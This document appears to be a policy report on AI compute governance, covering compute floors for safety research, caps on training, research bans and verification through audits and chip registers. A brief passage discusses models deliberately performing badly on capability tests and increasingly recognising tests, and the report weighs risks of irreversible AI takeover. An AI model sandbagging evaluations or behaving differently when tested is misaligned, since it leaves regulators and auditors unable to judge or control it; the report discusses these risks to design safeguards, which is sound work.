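Gan mainly asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, capability research reaches each new level of capability on the same date as it would have otherwise. Gan lets customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of their service during the 18 months. He assumes that this value is proportional to the square root of the compute behind it, so customers can give up about 22 percent of their compute within that limit. Their share of total compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and the share for safety research rises from 5 to 14.8 percent.

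If the compute comes from capability research, safety researchers also have more time before each new level of capability. In Gan's main case, moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 25 percent more than moving one from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the end of capability research, when the company can offer them the compute it used for that research.

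The better source of safety compute therefore depends on how much of the company's compute customers could use once capability research ended. In Gan's main case, the break-even point is 63.5 percent. Above that, customers would lose a lot from a delay in that research, so it is better to take the safety compute from them now. Below it, some should come from capability research too.

Suppose customers could use all the freed compute, which would give them 95 percent of the total. Taking compute from customers would then reduce risk by about a third more than taking it from capability research, for the same loss of service. If customers could not use more than their original 45 percent, for instance because chips built for training were poorly suited to serving them, taking compute from research would reduce risk by about a third more than taking it from customers.

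Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Changed assumption | Break-even share | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on later use by customers |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Pace responds less to compute (exponent 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98.2% | Capability research |
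| Pace is proportional to compute (exponent 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of service value | 106.5% | Capability research |
| Value of service rises less with extra compute (exponent 0.25) | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Value of service rises more with extra compute (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% | Customers |

If the break-even share is above 95 percent, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use later. Losing one percentage point delays capability research less when its share is already large, and customers are hurt more by each further unit they lose once they have given up a lot.

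The length of the period hardly matters. With 9 or 36 months instead of 18, the break-even share stays between 60 and 64 percent.

Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. In his model, a company should move compute away from capability research whenever that research has more than a 64 percent share, so he concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research before it rations its customers further. But the 73 percent includes free users and safety research. Without them, at least about 62 percent remains, and some of that is Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude. The accounts therefore put capability research's share close to 64 percent, but they don't show whether it is above or below.

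Evidence on prices supports Gan's conclusion more strongly. A study he cites found that demand for AI output responds only moderately to price in the short run. In his model, this means that extra compute quickly becomes less valuable to customers, so they lose little from a delay and the compute should be taken from capability research. Demand may respond more over a longer period, which would weaken the case.

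A government would need different rules to put either answer into practice. If customers could never use more than 45 percent of compute, the best fixed division in Gan's model gives 40.7 percent to capability research, 14.3 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The government could set the safety and customer shares as minimums and leave the rest for capability research. If it set only the safety minimum, the company would decide whether to take that compute from capability research or from customers, and a company in a race would have a reason to protect its capability research.

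Gan assumes that a company's total compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the government does, so he leaves out a third source of safety compute, which is buying more. For a moderate floor at Anthropic, buying more looked more likely than taking compute from either of the two uses Gan compares, so his comparison matters most when chips are scarce or the floor is high.

### The assumed risks

Gan reports that safety research funded by customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Both figures follow from judgments that the AI Futures Project made up "for the sake of example", so neither is an estimate of the real risk. Those judgments are an 18-month period at full speed, a 75 percent chance that AI takes control irreversibly, and a 40 percent chance under good regulation.

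Gan interprets the 40 percent as the result of pausing for 12 months at the start while safety research continues. This assumption makes safety research very productive in his model and accounts for much of the fall to 51 percent. If the same pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, the result would be 58 percent instead of 51. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, the safety compute would cut it to 14 percent.

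The comparisons between policies are more useful. If the company keeps safety's share of compute constant, the risk falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Varying the share over time lowers the risk further, to 51 percent, without a greater loss of service to customers. The company starts by giving safety more than a third of its compute and reduces the share to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early on, the company has fewer chips and weaker models, so customers lose less service for each percentage point of compute that goes to safety.

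This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5 percent and raise the floor later. Gan assumes the regulator already knows how to enforce the rule, whereas the AI Futures Project expects to learn from a low floor first. A government could do both by testing a low floor before AI can fully automate software engineering and imposing the high one once it can.

Gan also assumes that a single company carries out the rule, that the regulator can see how it uses all its compute, and that the company has no aims of its own. Gan represents the company's rivals with a 12-month limit on delay. The model therefore can't show how much compute a company would relabel, or whether two competing companies would respond differently.

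Even with perfect enforcement, a fixed rule in Gan's model falls short mainly when safety work also advances capability. In his cases with this spillover, a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research, the same ratio the AI Futures Project assumes. In his main case, a regulator who learned in advance whether spillover was present could avoid the shortfall entirely, but learning whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

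This is another reason for companies to publish their safety research. Outsiders can then see how often it improves capability, and the government can adjust the floor.

### Objections and bills

The AI Futures Project thinks that the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation, though some measures may need approval from Congress. A commenter on its blog doubted that existing law allows this. No statute mentions compute allocation, so the government would probably have to rely on a general law such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court has ruled that the first does not authorise peacetime tariffs, and nobody has used either law to slow a technology.

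A new law would be hard to pass. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats after the November 2026 elections, and an AI bill could probably get the other four from Republicans. But President Trump opposes pacing, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

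Two federal drafts reported in September and November 2026 propose other safety measures instead of minimum shares of compute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic's draft would require testing, published safety plans and regular outside reviews, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Gan points out that the voluntary White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, doesn't set aside compute for safety research either.

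KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that California State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, publish the figures and have them independently verified.

A floor set as a share of research works differently from one set as a share of all compute. Suppose the law required 25 percent of research compute to go to safety. The company with 60 units for capability research and 10 for safety could meet the floor by moving 7.5 units from capability to safety. If it took the compute from customers instead, it would have to move 10 units, because its total research would grow. The rule would therefore give the company some reason to cut capability research without forcing it to. If the law counted spending instead of compute, salaries would count too.

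Some supporters of pacing want a milder rule than the two floors. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as capability rises further. The best public model scored 169 at the time. ptd admits the commitment isn't enough but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent. But without a floor for customers, companies could meet the commitment and still use up to 75 percent of their compute for capability research.

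Under the Institute for Progress's proposal, the government would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move compute and staff elsewhere only if they crossed a threshold. The institute also warns against creating a regulator that someone could misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. The AI Futures Project considers fixed shares relatively safe from such misuse, because they apply equally to every leading company and a government can't easily use them to punish one it dislikes.

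The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot with a minimum safety share of roughly 5 to 20 percent of compute, mainly to work out what companies should have to publish. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any government or company had begun one.

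## Designing limits that resist substitution

No government has tried a cap or a floor on AI compute, so nobody has measured how well safeguards against substitution work on AI developers. But the leaks in earlier limits suggest where safeguards should go. All of these safeguards have drawbacks, and some would move the substitution elsewhere instead of stopping it.

### Counting everything behind a model

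A cap on a single training run leaves out much of the compute used to develop a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute the developer uses on the project, including what it uses to create training data, train a teacher model for distillation and train versions it later discards.

Existing laws count less. California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic data. For a hypothetical project, the totals differ by a factor of about two:

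| Activity | FLOP | SB 53 | AI Act | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | 1 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Counted | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | 5 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Discarded versions | 3 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counted |
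| Total clearly counted | | 8 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

SB 53 applies only above 10^26 FLOP, so it probably wouldn't cover this project. The AI Act's wording is broader and may also cover the teacher model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are more lenient towards companies that build on someone else's model. Such a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

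Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show that a narrow count can leave out part of what went into a model. V3 learned partly from outputs of the reasoning model R1, but DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for V3 excluded R1's training. That omission may have been small, since R1's additional training cost only about 5 percent as much as V3's. The figure also excluded the research and experiments behind V3, which probably cost far more.

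Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of the training data or testing for threats to national security. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. Developers would have an incentive to relabel other work as exempt, but the resulting weakening of the limit could be tolerable. If safety work takes 6 percent of research compute, as Anthropic estimated for one week, exempting all of it would let a developer do only about 6 percent more of its other research.

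Separate thresholds for compute and spending would close another gap. A developer that pays people to write training data, instead of generating it with a model, uses less compute but spends more. It might stay below the compute threshold but still exceed the spending threshold.

Casper and colleagues also exclude open models and data that a developer gets free from others, because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace. They suggest an exception for anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so. The exclusion is practical, but it lets a capped developer build on a large open model from abroad.

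The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommended a narrower count that leaves out repeated calculations and discarded versions. Casper and colleagues consider these exclusions loopholes. But a broad count is hard to apply to research that serves several models. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP on experiments and applies the results to four models. Adding the full amount to each model's total counts it four times. Dividing it equally among the models lets the developer lower each model's total by releasing more models.

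### Rules for the whole developer

If a rule covers a developer's yearly total, nobody has to assign experiments to particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommend attaching duties to companies in this way. In their example, the duties apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

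They argue that a model's training compute is becoming a worse guide to what it can do. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP, yet it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Training compute is also harder to count if a model keeps learning after release, or if one model helps invent the next. Suppose a model trained with 10^27 FLOP discovers a method that produces an equally capable successor with 10^25. A law based on training compute has to specify whether the first model's duties also apply to the successor. Under a law that regulates the company instead, both models belong to the same regulated developer.

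Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a threshold that triggers duties such as disclosure, not a cap. A government could adapt the idea by limiting how much compute a company may use for research in a year. Ten runs of 10^25 FLOP would use up as much of the allowance as one run of 10^26, and compute used for experiments, generating synthetic data and running AI researchers would count too. The company could still put its whole allowance into one very large run, so a government worried about the most capable models would also need to limit the size of each run.

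The main practical difficulty is separating compute used for research from compute used to serve customers, since both run on the same chips. A cap on all of a company's compute would avoid this problem, but it would penalise the company for gaining customers. A cap on each company also doesn't limit the industry's total. If five companies may each use 10^27 FLOP a year, a sixth can add another 10^27.

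A company might also divide its spending among several firms to stay below the threshold. Regulators have dealt with this before, for instance by testing whether the same owner controls several banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious among the few companies at the frontier.

The rule's coverage of smaller developers is a more serious gap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs $1 billion of compute today will need about $110 million in two years, and its developer may fall outside the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous models behind the frontier.

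### Restricting training, chips and research together

MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is part of a draft treaty that also restricts chips and research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out its text. They want a halt that could last for decades, because they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. The draft treats training runs according to their size:

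| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using only approved techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The limit on post-training mainly targets models that already exist. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Governments can't recall the open ones, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them substantially. The limit is strict. If DeepSeek used its chips as efficiently as in the main training run, turning V3 into R1 took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which the draft would have prohibited.

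The chip rules are meant to make the training limits enforceable. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities and register it. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic but optimistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

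The draft restricts research because better methods would otherwise weaken the training limit. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. A technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

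The draft covers more substitutes than any of the other rules, but it is weak on inference because it lets companies keep running existing models under supervision. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that these models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially. That assumption is harder to defend now that Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. Scher and colleagues recognised that once models can automate much of AI research, governments would need to control inference too, by more invasive means.

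They also acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They don't think the political will for it exists yet.

### Policing research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research, including interviews, search warrants and automated code review. A chip register would not be enough, because about half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue used less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and the draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all the small clusters capable of such work.

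Inspectors may have a better chance of detecting a secret discovery when someone tries to use it. The largest clusters are the easiest to monitor, and inspectors there could check the training code for undeclared methods. This would not stop a government from using the discovery in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

Few enough people matter to the research that monitoring them is conceivable. Scher puts the number at thousands or tens of thousands, and guesses that making the research illegal would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. Scher calls this guess speculative, and it depends on credible enforcement. A ban would also matter less once AI models can do the research, because a secret project would then need chips but few or no experts.

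Even an effective ban would let governments monitor researchers' computers and review papers before publication. Scher warns that some could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The line between banned and permitted research would also be hard to draw, because a better way to train a medical model may improve general models too.

American courts might not accept such a ban. Scher and colleagues compare it to the law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court might have ruled on whether that law violates freedom of speech in a 1979 case about plans to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

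Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence is the greater authoritarian danger, because it could give unrivalled power to the few people who control it. This argument is only as strong as the case that superintelligence is near. A government that wants to slow AI by a year or two could accept that its cap will become somewhat less effective and leave research unrestricted.

### Limiting results

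A limit on what models can do would apply regardless of which inputs a developer substitutes. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit, but they chose to limit FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Tests after training can detect a model that exceeds the limit only once it already exists.

A developer could also deliberately make its model perform badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, and by having AI auditors review the developer's work for signs of it. Scher is more cautious because models increasingly recognise tests. Scher would treat a result only as a reason to investigate further.

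If restrictions begin when a developer discovers a dangerous ability, even a developer that follows the rules has a reason not to test for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore prefer rules that cover large developers before anyone finds such an ability.

The AI Futures Project also suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research. A model's age is much easier to establish than its ability, provided that an old model counts as new once it is trained further. The rule slows the process in which each model helps to build the next, and it becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If progress became twice as fast, a nine-month-old model would be as far behind as an 18-month-old one is now. In the project's modelling, progress under the age limit is faster than under the project's compute floors at lower levels of capability, but slower at higher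 levels, where the project thinks delay is most valuable.

Oddly, customers could use the newest models before the company's own researchers could. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research when an employee asks a new model to fix some code. Exempting safety research would bring back the problem of defining it, but without an exemption, the limit would slow safety research too. The age limit doesn't reduce a company's compute, so the company could use the chips that would have run newer AI researchers for larger experiments.

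The AI Futures Project's ideal policy would limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes a catastrophe such as an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. A company could then comply by using a safer but less efficient method, without necessarily slowing down.

But a monthly limit on risk does not limit the total risk. If three companies each ran a risk of 1 percent a month, their combined risk would reach 42 percent after 18 months and 60 percent after 30. If they slowed down but kept their monthly risk at the maximum, the extra months would raise the total. A government would also need a limit for the whole period.

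The estimates would also be subjective. Aviation regulators, who allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, can learn from past flights and component tests. Nobody has comparable records of AI takeovers. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates. A government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with fixed compute shares.

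### Lowering the limit

A compute cap becomes less effective as methods improve, so someone has to be able to lower it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes giving this power to an international agency. Casper and colleagues recommend regular reviews of thresholds and accounting rules, for example every three or six months.

Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a FLOP limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and at first the United States and China would each have a veto on the council. Conferences to review the whole agreement take place only every three years. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could, after three years, train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

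The veto protects the existing limit from governments that want to raise it. But when a limit weakens by itself, a government can also loosen it by vetoing any change. Under a fixed schedule of reductions, a veto would instead keep the cap falling. For instance, the cap could fall by two thirds every year unless both governments voted to stop the reduction.

The right rate for lowering the cap is uncertain. If methods improved tenfold a year and the schedule were based on threefold improvement, the cap would allow about 11 times as much effective compute after two years as it did at the start. If a ban on research worked and methods stopped improving, the schedule would take away capabilities that everyone had considered safe.

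Barnett pointed out that a lower cap also requires inspectors to watch smaller clusters. If the cap had to fall threefold a year to give the same protection, the draft's limit of 16 H100s for unregistered clusters would drop below two within two years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could extend such controls to ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try. No schedule for lowering the cap can solve this problem, so a compute cap without a ban on research would probably work only temporarily.

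### Baselines and audits for earmarks

To stop a company from withdrawing its own compute from safety work, an earmark needs a baseline that grows with the company's budget. American maintenance-of-effort rules usually use last year's amount, which falls behind as the budget grows, so last year's share of the budget would be a better baseline.

Suppose a company's own compute has grown from 100 to 200 units in a year, and it prefers to use a tenth of whatever it has for safety research. A foundation then gives it 5 more units for that purpose:

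| Minimum for the company's own contribution | Own units for safety | Total for safety | Added by the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| Last year's amount, 10 units | 15.5 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| Last year's share, 10 percent | 20 | 25 | 5 |

This baseline fails if the company already planned to do more. If it had planned to raise safety's share to 12 percent, it would have provided 24 units without the gift. With the gift, it could provide 20 and still meet the requirement, so the gift would add only 1 unit.

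Baselines from past behaviour are also unfair, because they hold a company that neglected safety to a lower standard than one that devoted more to it. A company that expects the rule has a reason to keep its safety share low in the year that sets the baseline. A common minimum share avoids these problems, but it doesn't stop a company that is already above the minimum from cutting back to it.

An auditor has to see the company's whole compute budget to enforce any of this. If the auditor sees only the foundation's project, all 5 units will seem to have gone to safety, even if the company has withdrawn 4.5 of its own units from safety. The audit also has to use the same definition of safety work every year, or the company can raise the safety share by relabelling other work as safety work.

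Companies will object that such an audit exposes their plans and their customers' data. The AI Futures Project mentions tapping the data centre's network as one option for measuring how a company divides its compute. It acknowledges the privacy problem but thinks technical safeguards may reduce it.

### Auditors, chip records and hardware checks

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, and four include checks built into the chips. Permanent inspectors have a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

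Auditors inside an AI company can question staff and compare the answers with the records. This helps in disputes about the purpose of a calculation, which a meter can't show. But auditors couldn't read everything that thousands of AI agents do. Scher suggests that AI reviewers screen the code and report only possible violations. Auditors would then have to check that the reviewers see all the code and that nobody has tricked the reviewers.

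Whistleblowers can reveal what auditors don't see, including secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Scher suggests as a model, offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Cloud providers already keep records that would help. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total compute twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors. Providers would calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed reached and the number of seconds the chips ran. By this formula, 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed for 30 days perform about 10^24 FLOP.

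Reports every six months would usually reveal such a run only after it had finished, and they wouldn't show whether the customer had trained a model or run one. They therefore suit a yearly cap better than a ban on particular training runs. Providers would have to share the reports, because no provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers registers of chips feasible in the near term but says meters inside chips are much less ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own FLOP and memory use, and engineers could in principle add a licence that sets a maximum. But there are no working prototypes of governance systems built into chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring of this kind would take two to five years to develop, and manufacturers would then need more time to put it into chips.

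Inspectors could use simpler checks until then. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, which means slow network cables could limit a cluster to inference. The cables would have to be very slow, because DeepSeek trained V3 despite the H800's reduced connection speed. New training methods could also weaken this check.

Spreading training over many small sites weakens a register that covers only clusters above a certain size. The best defence is to register individual chips, wherever they are. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that distributed training is less efficient and needs more chips in total, which makes it harder to hide from a register that covers most chips. MIRI's draft also counts chips at separate sites as one cluster if they work together.

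Future chips could help verify where they are. A chip would reply to a signal from a server at a known place, and since the reply can't travel faster than light, its delay limits how far away the chip can be. Many chips already in use lack the necessary firmware, so they can't be checked this way for as long as they remain in use. Governments can still track sales and look for unregistered sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

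### Rules, substitutes and defences

There is much better evidence that developers have substitutes than that any of these defences would stop them:

| Rule | Likely substitute | Defence | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each training run | More runs, reinforcement learning and inference | Count all compute, and cap the developer's yearly research total | OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more training compute | Auditors must separate research from service to customers |
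| Fixed cap on FLOP | Better algorithms and data | Lower the cap on a schedule, or restrict research | Efficiency has probably improved at least threefold a year | Monitoring of ever smaller clusters, or of researchers |
| Yearly cap on each developer | Research at affiliated or smaller companies | Treat companies under common control as one, and cap the industry's total | Bank regulators use such tests, but nobody has tried them on AI developers | More companies to supervise |
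| Register of large clusters | Small or secret sites | Register individual chips, check locations and reward whistleblowers | Registers are feasible soon, but many existing chips can't prove their location | Disclosure of chip locations and sales |
| Limit on measured capability | Deliberately poor test results | Train the model further before testing, and review the developer's work | Models increasingly recognise tests | Deep access to unreleased models |
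| Minimum age for models used in AI research | Human researchers and larger experiments | Add a cap on research compute | Only the AI Futures Project's modelling | Slower research, including safety research |
| Limit on assessed risk | Pressure on assessors for low estimates | Use several independent assessors and limit the total risk | No record of past AI takeovers to check estimates against | Dependence on subjective judgment |
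| Minimum share for safety | Compute taken from customers, or relabelled work | Add a minimum share for customers and audit the whole budget | Anthropic's accounts suggest it would rent more compute first, and no pilot exists | Less compute for capability research, and less privacy |
| Gift earmarked for safety | Withdrawal of the company's own compute | Require a minimum share from the company's own compute | An extra dollar of Title I money added 98 cents to school revenue after one year and nothing after three | Companies with a good record face the highest baseline |
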